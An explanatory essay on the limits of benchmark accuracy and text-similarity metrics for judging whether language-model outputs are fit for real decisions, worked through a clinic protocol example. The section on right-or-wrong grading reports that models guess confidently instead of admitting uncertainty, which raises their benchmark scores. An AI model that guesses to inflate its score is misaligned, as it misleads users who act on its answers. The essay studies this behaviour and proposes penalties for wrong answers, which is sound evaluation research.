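# Why benchmark accuracy and text-similarity scores do not show whether language-model outputs are fit for decisions

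## What benchmarks score and what decisions require

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the replies, and researchers use it to compare models. People outside research use the scores too. Zhu (2026) points out in *One Capability or Many?* that public rankings now influence which models organisations buy and which ones regulators examine. NIST, the US standards agency, also counts procurement among the decisions that good evaluation practice informs. Its January 2026 notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective of an evaluation.

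Someone who buys a language model judges the model in general, but someone who acts on a particular output, for example by changing a prescription or a budget, also judges that output. The two most common kinds of score support this second judgement less than they seem to. Accuracy is the share of tasks on which the output matches a stored answer, and text similarity measures how closely an output resembles a reference text.

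### Items, keys and scores

A benchmark is a set of items, each a single question or task. For most items, the makers also record the answer they will accept as right. This answer is called the key, or the reference if it is a longer passage.

The simplest benchmark item is a multiple-choice question, such as "A lack of which vitamin causes scurvy?", with four options. The correct answer, vitamin C, is option B. A reply of B scores 1 and any other reply scores 0, so a model that picks the right letter on 870 of 1,000 such items has an accuracy of 87%. MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, is scored this way. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes MedQA as one of the first benchmarks for medical use and reports a growing view that such tests measure recall of facts more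 than usefulness in practice.

A summary can be worded correctly in many ways, and one that closely matches an expert's wording can still omit a detail that a decision depends on. Suppose an expert's reference summary of a clinical trial reads: "The five-day course worked as well as the ten-day course in adults under 65." A model produces the same sentence without the words "under 65". A text-similarity score, which counts shared words or compares numerical representations of meaning, will be high because almost everything matches. But the two missing words are the ones a doctor with elderly patients most needs. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) explains that ROUGE, a widely used text-similarity score, measures similarity in wording but doesn't check whether the text is correct.

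In a forecasting benchmark, the model gives a probability. In March someone asks how likely it is that the national guideline will recommend the five-day course by the end of the year, and the model answers 0.8. If the guideline recommends it by then, the outcome counts as 1 and the squared error is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If not, the outcome counts as 0 and the squared error is 0.64. The Brier score is the average of these errors over many questions, and lower is better. Forecasting benchmarks are somewhat closer to real decisions than exams are, because the answers depend on later events rather than a key written in advance.

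### A decision at a clinic

Suppose the doctors at a small clinic prescribe ten days of an antibiotic for a common chest infection, and a new trial suggests that five would be enough. The clinic's manager is deciding whether to change the treatment protocol to five days and asks a language model, giving it the trial report, the national guideline (which still recommends ten days) and a description of the clinic's patients.

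An output is fit for a stated decision if, given the decision's costs, relying on it leads to better choices than the available alternative. The same paragraph could be fit for drafting a staff meeting agenda and unfit for changing prescriptions. The costs matter because a relapse and a few unnecessary pills are not equally bad. The alternative matters because the manager could follow the guideline or call a pharmacist, and a correct answer improves nothing if either would have given the same one. Even a rather flawed answer may be fit if the only alternative is guesswork.

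The ways in which the manager could go wrong by trusting the output point to four properties that it should have.

An answer is robust if it stays the same under irrelevant changes to the question and changes when a decisive fact changes. The manager might paste in the guideline before or after the trial, or ask "should we stay with ten days?" instead of "should we move to five?". These differences don't affect the patients, so the recommendation should stay the same. But the trial excluded people with weakened immune systems, so if a third of the clinic's patients had weakened immune systems, the recommendation should change.

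Support by evidence, or evidence grounding, means that the answer depends on the evidence supplied and would change if someone removed or reversed that evidence. If the trial had found more relapses after five days, the model should no longer recommend five days. A model that would recommend five days either way is relying on something else, perhaps a trend towards shorter courses in its training text. Its recommendation may be right this time, but the manager cannot tell when it will be wrong.

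The trial and the guideline also conflict. A good output identifies this conflict and either explains which document better fits these patients or states that the two do not settle the matter. An output of only "five days" hides from the doctors that they would be departing from national guidance.

The last property is decision relevance, the degree to which an output can improve its reader's choice. An accurate history of the antibiotic would not help the reader choose between protocols. Estimates of relapses and side effects under each protocol would help a good deal, as would a note on which patients to exempt.

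### The argument, premise by premise

The case against reading fitness off a score has four steps, the last of which is the conclusion:

1. A decision such as the clinic's needs outputs that are robust, supported by the evidence, open about conflicts and relevant to the choice.
2. The usual benchmark score depends only on how well outputs agree with a key or a reference.
3. Two systems can agree with the key equally well and differ in those properties.
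4. So the score alone does not establish that the outputs are fit for the decision.

The manager has one answer to a question with no answer key, and must judge it by other signs. How the model reached the answer would not matter if the model were always right, but the manager does not have such a model. How much each property matters also depends on the decision. For instance, how the model handles conflicts between documents does not matter when all the documents agree.

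On the second premise, McKinney and colleagues note that typical scoring methods treat an output as correct if it matches the reference answer, whatever the reasoning behind it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, and 40.7% relied on it alone. The premise does not apply to every benchmark, since 17.1% used a language model as a judge for at least some items and 13.0% used human ratings, and a judge can in principle consider more than whether an output matches the reference answer.

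The clinic's question can illustrate the third premise if we treat it as a benchmark item with the key "five days". One system gets that answer from the trial report, and another gets it because it has learned to choose the shorter course. Both score 1, and only a version of the item with the trial's result reversed would distinguish them. Two systems can also get the same score on a whole benchmark for different reasons. McKinney and colleagues describe a set of clinical notes of which 5% document a certain condition, so a model that always answers "negative" scores 95% and misses every case. On 100 such notes, a second model could also score 95% by finding all five cases and raising five false alarms.

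Let S be the score and P one of the four properties. If two systems A and B have S(A) = S(B) but P(A) ≠ P(B), then no rule that takes only S as its input can give the right value of P for both. One such pair is enough to prove that the score does not determine the property, but it leaves open how often such pairs occur among real models.

### Guaranteeing and predicting

A defender of benchmarks could accept all of this and still argue that scores are useful for choosing a model. A written driving test does not guarantee safe driving, but an insurer who found that people with high marks had fewer crashes would be right to use the marks. Similarly, the models with the highest accuracy may also be the ones that follow the evidence and notice conflicts. If so, the manager could choose a model by its score and rarely regret it.

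This is the best objection to the argument, and it depends on the difference between guaranteeing a property and predicting it. A score guarantees a property if every system that could have the score must also have the property. The third premise provides a counterexample, which is enough to refute a guarantee. A score predicts a property if systems with higher scores tend to have more of it, among the systems and tasks that the decision-maker will encounter. Counterexamples do not refute a tendency, so anyone who claims either that scores predict fitness or that they don't needs data to support the claim.

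Some of the data support the defender. Zhu analysed a leaderboard as of 6 July 2026, using the 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting) that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order. Zhu then held out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the others. For the four economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools over several steps, a plain average of the remaining scores accounted for 77% of the variation between models. A model's general performance is therefore a good guide to how it will do on a new test.

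It is unclear how far this helps the clinic, because Zhu predicted another benchmark score, and the study leaves open whether the scores predict performance on realistic professional tasks. Differences in release date also inflate the agreement. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so the main factor behind the scores follows release date fairly closely (R² = 0.505), but a buyer choosing between two models from the same month cannot rely on that trend. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, similarly warns that any two benchmarks will correlate unless the analyst controls for general strength, because strong models do well everywhere. Finally, a correlation only helps to rank models. The manager needs to know whether the output is better than the guideline or the pharmacist, and even the top-ranked model may fall short of that.

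### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because they cannot observe intelligence or conscientiousness directly and must justify their tests in some other way. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a score supports the claim that people use it to make. The "construct" is what the claim is about, such as reasoning ability. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) recounts that the professional standards for testing in the United States tie validity to how well evidence and theory "support the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses of tests". Some theorists object that this conflates what a score means with what people should do with it. But a clinic needs scores that support its intended use, and under this definition a benchmark can be valid for ranking models and invalid for deciding on a protocol.

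Construct validity depends on several kinds of evidence, so a benchmark doesn't simply have it or lack it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, distinguishes evidence about whether the items cover the subject, whether scores relate as expected to scores on similar and on different tests, and whether scores support claims about later behaviour in use. The defender's objection relies on the last kind.

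Many papers that introduce benchmarks give no evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, found 445 that introduced a benchmark, and divided them among 29 expert reviewers. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A benchmark without a validity study may still be a good one. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read.

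The validity of a benchmark score depends on the claim it is used to support. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, to be generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, but they are more doubtful of it as a measure of logical reasoning. A claim about treatment protocols would be even further from what GSM8K tests.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks measured different things, a model's rank on one reasoning benchmark should match its rank on other reasoning benchmarks more closely than its rank on knowledge benchmarks, but often it did not. In some comparisons, the scoring format predicted which benchmarks would produce similar rankings better than the shared concept did. Rankings on BBQ, a well-known test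 of social bias, resembled those on the reasoning benchmarks. A typical BBQ-style item is "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?", and the correct choice is that the question can't be answered. A model may get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, which may explain much of the overlap. Even so, both their result and Zhu's reflect the tendency of benchmark scores to move together. This makes one score a good predictor of another, but it also means that a label such as "medical reasoning" may add little to what the manager already knew about the model's overall strength. Neither study measured whether models with higher scores handle evidence or conflicts better.

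Researchers who compare benchmark scores with results closer to practice have often found a gap. *Gold vs. Translation* cites research in which high scores on medical exam benchmarks did not predict performance on real clinical records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automated tests in controlled settings often overestimate how useful systems are in practice. Despite such a gap, a benchmark can still predict which models will do better. If every model scored twenty points lower in clinical practice than on the exam, the exam would still put them in the right order, and its scores would be misleading only about whether the best model was good enough.

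*Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, asks testers to record whether they are treating a benchmark as a direct measure of the thing of interest, as conceptually related to it, or as a predictor of a later outcome. It also warns that automatic grading encourages evaluators to test whatever a machine can score easily.

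*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) sorts the assumptions behind a medical benchmark by the data needed to check them. Task assumptions concern whether the test resembles real use, for example whether patients or doctors wrote the questions, and can be checked with records of conversations. Outcome assumptions concern what happens afterwards, such as whether people follow the advice and whether they get better. In one trial with members of the public, accuracy fell from 95% for the models alone to 34% for people using them. Raman and colleagues attribute about 31 points of the drop to task assumptions and 30 to outcome assumptions, though they offer the split as an illustration from a single study that may not carry over to others. They say a better benchmark can repair the first part of such a gap, while the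 second requires behavioural studies or trials. The clinic manager could check the task assumptions fairly easily by putting some of the clinic's own past questions to the model. The clinic would have to follow its patients to find out whether they do better under a protocol changed on the model's advice.

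## Text-similarity scores

The clinic's manager receives advice as a paragraph, which is harder for a program to mark than a multiple-choice answer. Text-similarity scores rate the paragraph by comparing it with a reference text. Researchers designed the best-known scores to compare translation and summarisation systems over many texts, but the manager must judge a single recommendation.

### Counting shared words: BLEU and ROUGE

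In the early 2000s, developers of translation software wanted to check the effect of each day's changes, but human evaluations took weeks or months. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU* (2002), proposed a fast substitute that counts the word sequences a machine translation shares with professional translations of the same text. A sequence of n consecutive words is an n-gram, so "kidney failure" is a 2-gram. The calculation has four steps:

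1. For each n from 1 to 4, count the n-grams in the output that also occur in a reference. A repeated n-gram earns credit only as many times as it occurs in a single reference. Without this limit, the output "the the the the the the the" would match "The cat is on the mat" perfectly. With it, only two of the seven words count.
2. Divide each count by the number of n-grams in the output. This gives the precision pₙ, the share of the output that matches.
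3. Take the geometric mean of the four precisions.
4. Multiply by a brevity penalty, BP, so that a system cannot score well by producing only a few safe words.

If c is the total length of the outputs and r the total length of the references, the formulas are:

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The score runs from 0 to 1, but good translations can score low because there are many ways to translate a sentence. In the original study, a human translator scored 0.26 against two reference translations and 0.35 against four.

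Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, did something similar for summaries. The measures in *ROUGE* count the units that a machine-written summary shares with summaries written by people. The R stands for "recall-oriented": recall is the share of the reference that appears in the output, so it falls when a summary leaves something out. For ROUGE-N the units are n-grams:

Recall R = shared n-grams / n-grams in the reference

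Precision P = shared n-grams / n-grams in the output

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Many researchers report F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. ROUGE-L uses the length of the longest common subsequence instead of the number of shared n-grams. This subsequence is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference, and precision is its length divided by the number of words in the output.

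### One missing word

Suppose the reference is "Do not give the drug to patients with kidney failure", and a model leaves out "not". All nine words of the output occur in the ten-word reference, so ROUGE-1 precision is 9/9, recall is 9/10 and F1 is about 0.95. Of the output's eight 2-grams, only "do give" is missing from the reference, so ROUGE-2 precision is 7/8, recall is 7/9 and F1 is about 0.82.

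| Output | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do give the drug to patients with kidney failure | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Do not give the drug to patients with liver failure | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Avoid this medicine in people whose kidneys have failed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The reference with its words in reverse order | 1.00 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

The two dangerous outputs score high, and the correct paraphrase scores 0 because it shares no word with the reference. Some versions of ROUGE strip word endings first, so that "kidneys" matches "kidney", but this raises the paraphrase's ROUGE-1 only to about 0.11. A second reference with different wording would help the paraphrase more, but it would not lower the score of the output that lacks "not", because every word still counts equally.

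Papineni and colleagues knew that their score could misjudge single sentences. In their example, a system that writes "East Asian economy" when every reference has "economy of East Asia" loses most of its credit for longer matches. They argue that such accidents affect all systems alike and cancel out over a large test set. This defence is reasonable for choosing between two translation systems, but the average doesn't help a doctor who is acting on one sentence.

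### Comparing meanings: BERTScore

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, tried to give credit for the same meaning in different words. Their method uses BERT, a language model that turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector (a list of numbers). The vector depends on the words around it, so "bank" in a sentence about rivers gets a different vector from "bank" in a sentence about loans. The method then compares each word of the reference with each word of the output by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Each word keeps only its best match in the other text, and the score averages these matches. With reference words x₁ … xₘ and output words y₁ … yₖ:

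R = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/k) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F1 combines the two as before.

Comparing word vectors instead of exact words solves much of the problem with paraphrases. For the reference "people like foreign cars", Zhang and colleagues note that BLEU gives "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score than "consumers prefer imported cars". Word vectors can avoid this mistake by matching "foreign" with "imported". Likewise, "medicine" should match "drug" in the kidney example.

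BERTScore also handles changes in word order better. Zhang and colleagues tested this on true paraphrases and on false ones, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". The probability that a true paraphrase scored higher than a false one was 0.53 for BLEU, 0.54 for ROUGE-L and 0.69 for BERTScore, where 0.5 is chance. BERTScore therefore still gave the false paraphrase the higher score about three times in ten.

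McKinney and colleagues warn that scores based on word vectors can be insensitive to negations, numbers and names. The formula averages over words, so one missing word may lower the score only slightly. Suppose that "not" is dropped from the kidney warning, the nine remaining words match almost perfectly, and the closest match for "not" has a similarity of 0.5. Recall is then about 9.5/10, precision is about 1 and F1 is about 0.97. (Real values would differ somewhat, because removing a word also changes its neighbours' vectors.) The numbers "five" and "ten" occur in much the same contexts, so their vectors are likely to be close even when the difference matters to a patient.

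Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting that counts rare words more heavily, but it could make the negation problem worse. Each word's weight is −log(q), where q is the share of reference sentences that contain it. If half the references in a set of drug warnings contained "not" and one in a hundred contained "kidney", the weights would be about 0.7 and 4.6. "Kidney" would then count more than six times as much as "not", the word that makes the sentence a warning.

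All these scores also depend on the reference being right. El Filali and Bedar note that BERTScore, like ROUGE, does not check facts. If an expert's reference contains an outdated dose, a model that repeats the dose will score higher than one that corrects it.

### Agreement with human ratings

Similarity scores are usually defended on the grounds that they agree with human ratings, but the evidence Papineni and colleagues gave for BLEU is limited. They had ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers rate translations by three machine systems and two humans. The ratings' correlation with BLEU was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Each correlation covered only five points, with the human translators well ahead of the machines, and the English speakers judged only readability and fluency. The Chinese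 speakers, who could check the meaning, rated the two human translators about equally, while BLEU gave them 0.19 and 0.26.

Zhang and colleagues had far more data, from 149 translation systems. For translation into English from six of the seven source languages, BLEU's correlation with human ratings of whole systems was at least 0.97 and BERTScore's was at least 0.98. The exception was Turkish, which had only five systems. Agreement on individual sentences was much weaker. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if a score orders every pair of translations as people do and 0 if it does no better than chance, ranged from 0.15 to 0.42 for BLEU and from 0.26 to 0.55 for BERTScore. Leaving ties aside, even 0.55 means that the score orders about 22 pairs in 100 differently from people.

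How well a score agrees with human judgment also depends on the task. On image captions from twelve systems, ROUGE-L correlated at only 0.09 with the share of captions that people judged at least as good as human-written ones, and BLEU's correlation was slightly negative. BERTScore recall correlated at 0.89, but precision correlated at −0.11 and F1, which Zhang and colleagues generally recommend, at 0.32. A researcher with a new task would need human ratings to find out which version to trust.

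Even so, researchers apply the old correlations to new kinds of text. *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025) presents a system that analyses air quality during the January 2025 Los Angeles wildfires. The paper uses BERTScore to grade generated text and cites the score's high correlation with human judgment. However, the evidence from Zhang and colleagues comes from translations and captions. A sound policy recommendation can differ from the reference in content as well as wording, which is rare for a sound translation.

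### Grading software decisions by similarity

Dhar, Kakran and colleagues (2026), in *DRAFT-ing Architectural Design Decisions using LLMs*, tested similarity scores on text closer to the clinic's problem. Software teams often keep short records of their design decisions, such as whether to build a separate interface for outside partners. Each record describes the context and then the decision. Dhar and colleagues collected 4,344 of these records from public projects and gave language models the context from 870 of them. They then compared the models' decisions with the teams' recorded decisions, mainly using BERTScore.

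Researchers compared four methods: a plain prompt, a prompt with two similar past records, fine-tuning (further training on past records), and DRAFT, which combines fine-tuning with retrieved records. GPT-5, one of the strongest models available when they chose their models in September 2025, did worse than much smaller fine-tuned models.

| Model and method | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore precision | BERTScore recall | BERTScore F1 | Mean output length (tokens) |
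|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, DRAFT | 0.213 | 0.863 | 0.838 | 0.850 | 61 |
| Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuning | 0.186 | 0.833 | 0.836 | 0.834 | 128 |
| GPT-5, similar records in prompt | 0.146 | 0.794 | 0.838 | 0.815 | 605 |
| GPT-5, plain prompt | 0.138 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.812 | 672 |

The teams' own decisions had a median length of 73 tokens (words or parts of words), and GPT-5 wrote about nine times as much. Its BERTScore recall was practically the same as the best system's, which suggests that it covered the teams' decisions equally well. It scored lower only on precision, because most of what it wrote had no counterpart in the teams' short decisions.

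Length alone could produce much of the gap in ROUGE-1. If the reported figures are F1, as is usual, the score is twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the two texts. At GPT-5's typical length of 672 tokens, an answer that contained every word of a 73-token reference would score 2 × 73 / (672 + 73), or about 0.20, which is below the top system's 0.213. This calculation is rough because it applies typical lengths to every record. Length also explains less on a second task, in which the models wrote a whole record from its title and GPT-5's BERTScore recall was lower too.

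A shorter answer might be a better one, but the human ratings that Dhar and colleagues collected neither support nor contradict GPT-5's low rank. For each method, the researchers showed raters only the outputs of the model with the highest BERTScore, which was never GPT-5.

The ratings are relevant to the choice of method, but the raters disagreed. Two of the study's authors rated 64 records without knowing which method produced each output, and gave DRAFT the highest average for correctness (3.68 out of 5) and the plain prompt the lowest (3.38). Outside experts, a senior architect and two doctoral students with industry experience, rated 14 of the same records. They rated the prompt with similar records highest (3.82), the plain prompt second (3.46) and DRAFT lowest (2.82), although DRAFT had the highest BERTScore. With so few records, none of the differences from DRAFT was statistically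 reliable on this task. On the whole-record task, the experts' preference for the prompt with similar records over DRAFT (3.57 against 2.32) was statistically reliable.

The students most often criticised DRAFT for being too brief and leaving out the reasons for a decision. Dhar and colleagues criticised some of the plain prompt's outputs for being far too long or breaking off before the end. They conclude that resembling real records and being useful to an architect are "related but distinct goals". They suggest DRAFT for documents that should match a team's existing style, and the prompt with similar records for exploring a decision. The senior architect's ratings produced most of the experts' result, so it is weak evidence about architects in general, but in this case experienced readers still found the higher-scoring output less helpful.

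### Where overlap did better than a language-model judge

*Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (Šindelář and Bojar, 2025) reports a comparison that favours word overlap, crude as it is, over its natural replacement, a language model that reads and grades the answers. Three systems answered questions about supplied texts, including textbooks, lectures and fact-checks of politicians. The organisers measured ROUGE-L recall against reference answers, and a person rated a sample of answers for correctness.

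| Answering system | ROUGE-L recall (0–100) | Human rating for correctness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 49 | 3.35 |
| Llama-2-7b with a small DeepSeek model | 25 | 2.78 |
| Llama-3-8b | 2 | 2.00 |

ROUGE-L and the human rater ranked the three systems in the same order. This agreement is weak evidence for ROUGE-L because it could easily happen by chance with so few systems, the rater had little time for each answer, and many answers had technical faults that made them obviously wrong. Llama-3-8b's score is also so low partly because it left many questions unanswered. It scored 19 on the questions that all three systems answered.

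The agreement was weaker within some groups of questions. On popular-science material, GPT-4.1-nano had a ROUGE-L recall of 8 out of 100, yet the rater gave its answers an average of 4.38 out of 5. The rater saw only one set of questions from that source, so the two figures don't cover exactly the same answers. Still, we would expect such a gap when correct answers use different words from the reference.

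The language-model judges also had serious problems. They scored answers from 0 to 100, and the organisers tested them with damaged items that nearly always deserved a score close to 0. Gemma-3-27b, which Šindelář and Bojar consider the best of the three judges, gave ordinary answers an average of 83. When the organisers shuffled the words of an answer or swapped in unrelated source material, its average fell to 33, while Mistral-7b's fell only from 62 to 55. In two further tests, the organisers garbled or replaced the question, or paired it with the answer to a different one, and Gemma-3-27b still gave averages of 59 and 67. Some of those scores were fair, because an answering system occasionally responded correctly that a question was impossible, but Šindelář and Bojar doubt that this explains most of them.

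These failures are good evidence against trusting a judge without testing it, but they don't show that overlap is the better method in general. ROUGE-L had the reference answer to compare with, whereas the judges had only the source text, the question and the answer. ROUGE-1 would have given a correct answer full marks even with its words shuffled. A system can raise its ROUGE-L recall by copying long stretches of the source, because extra words don't lower the score. The judges were also small models, far weaker than those available in late 2026. Šindelář and Bojar also write that the judges ranked GPT-4.1-nano last of the three answering systems, but the averages in their paper put it first, as the human rater did, so that part of their case against the judges is doubtful.

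### When overlap is a reasonable measure

Overlap scores work best when there are few acceptable ways to word an answer. If a model has to copy a drug's name or a trial's registration number from a document, a different wording is usually a mistake. Exact matching is safer for such short items because it gives no partial credit for a number with one wrong digit.

A text-similarity score is also useful for comparing versions of one system over many texts, which is what Papineni and colleagues had in mind. If a developer updates a summarisation tool and its average ROUGE score drops sharply, something has probably changed and a person should read the new summaries. The comparison is fairer when both versions produce summaries of about the same length and in the same style. Sometimes resemblance is the goal, as when a team wants its new records to read like its old ones.

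The clinic's manager is in none of these situations. The manager has a single recommendation, which could be sound in many wordings, and nobody has written a reference for it. If an expert had written one, the manager could follow that instead. A developer choosing a model for such clinics could collect references for past questions, but would first have to check on a sample that advice with higher scores tends to be better. To do that, the developer would need people to grade the advice, preferably against a rubric (a list of specific criteria), or would need to test the decisions people make with it, as in research on whether market digests help people trade.

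## Accuracy, unequal errors and confidence

When a model chooses a label instead of writing a paragraph, a program can count the correct choices without having to judge wording. But accuracy counts all wrong choices equally, and it usually scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. People who act on the output have reason to care which error the model made, and whether it gave a wrong answer or said it didn't know.

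### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose the clinic wants a language model to read the notes of 1,000 patients with chest infections and flag those who need hospital care. One hundred of them do. Model A misses 40 of these and raises 10 false alarms among the other 900 patients. Model B misses 5 and raises 45 false alarms. Each model makes 50 mistakes, so each is 95% accurate.

A missed patient may get much worse at home, while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary trip. If the clinic judges a miss to be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm is 20 × misses + false alarms.

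| Policy | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 10 | 95% | 810 |
| Model B | 5 | 45 | 95% | 145 |
| Flag everyone | 0 | 900 | 10% | 900 |
| Flag no one | 100 | 0 | 90% | 2,000 |

Model A is only slightly better than sending everyone to hospital, a policy with an accuracy of 10%. If a miss were more than about 22 times as bad as a false alarm, Model A would be worse than that policy. The choice between Models A and B depends less on the exact ratio. Model A has 35 more misses and 35 fewer false alarms than Model B, so Model B is better whenever a miss is worse than a false alarm.

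The same costs determine which patients the clinic should flag. Let p be the probability that a patient is seriously ill. Flagging the patient has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 1, and not flagging has an expected cost of p × 20. Flagging is worthwhile when

20p > 1 − p, or p > 1/21 ≈ 0.048

If a miss does harm M and a false alarm does harm F, flagging a patient has the lower expected harm when the probability of serious illness is above F / (F + M). When the two errors are equally harmful, this threshold is 1/2, which also gives the highest accuracy. If a clinic counts a miss as 20 times as harmful as a false alarm (M = 20, F = 1), its threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. For a patient with a 10% chance of serious illness, "not serious" is the label most likely to be right, but not flagging the patient has an expected harm of 2, compared with 0.9 for flagging. If the model reports only the label,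 the doctor doesn't see the 10% and can't apply the clinic's threshold.

This calculation leaves out any resources that correct choices use, such as the hospital bed that a seriously ill patient needs. It also depends on the clinic's judgment that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. A benchmark's makers cannot make that judgment for every user.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

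A model could also respond to many questions by saying that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual grading discourages this. In one of their examples of hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, they asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

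Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p, so guessing is better than declining whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

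Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies from 1 to 10, and under its grading instructions an honest "I don't know" may score lower than an answer rated fair despite factual errors. A year later, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reported that none of the four benchmarks it examined rewarded declining to answer.

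*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini was more accurate on this test, but when the researchers told both models never to decline, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. o4-mini's initial lead therefore came from guessing more often rather than from better recall of facts.

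A penalty for wrong answers removes the incentive. If a wrong answer loses L points and declining scores 0, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero when p > L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, we set L / (1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

L = t / (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) The formula is equivalent to the clinic's threshold, where L is the loss from a wrong answer and 1 is the loss from withholding a right one.

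With a penalty of L for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini scores 16.0 − 20.8L and o4-mini scores 20.6 − 76.8L, so GPT-5-mini scores higher once L exceeds about 0.08. A penalty that low suits a user who wants an answer whenever it has at least an 8% chance of being right, and few users are so tolerant of errors.

### Rankings under a penalty

Several results from 2026 show that a penalty for wrong answers can change which model ranks first. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a benchmark of factual questions on 42 topics from business, law, health and other fields. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. At the start of November 2026, the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, listed Claude Fable 5.1 first for accuracy, at 68%,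 but third for net score, at 46. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54.

These figures imply that Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and only 5% wrongly, and it left most of the others unanswered. Which model is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is to the user. If the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point, Claude Fable 5.1 would score higher than Gemini 4 Carbon. Declining more often does not always improve the net score. Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, the lowest share of any model, but its net score was not among the top three.

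Models with nearly the same accuracy can also differ widely in how often they give wrong answers. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3 Pro at 56% accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 55%, with net scores (percentage correct minus percentage wrong) of 16 and 33. Gemini 3 Pro therefore gave wrong answers to about 40% of the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro to about 22%.

Kalai and colleagues obtained more mixed results for four leading models on SimpleQA. They applied a penalty of 1 both with and without telling the models about it.

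| Model | Accuracy | Score with an unstated penalty | Score with a stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Gemini 3 Pro ranked first throughout. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from last place to second under the unstated penalty, when the three lower scores were close together, but was last again once the rule was stated. The researchers used default settings and did not intend a controlled comparison of the models.

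They also tried to reduce errors by having a model answer twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. Without a stated rule, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, but its score under a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models changed in the same directions, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the improvement.

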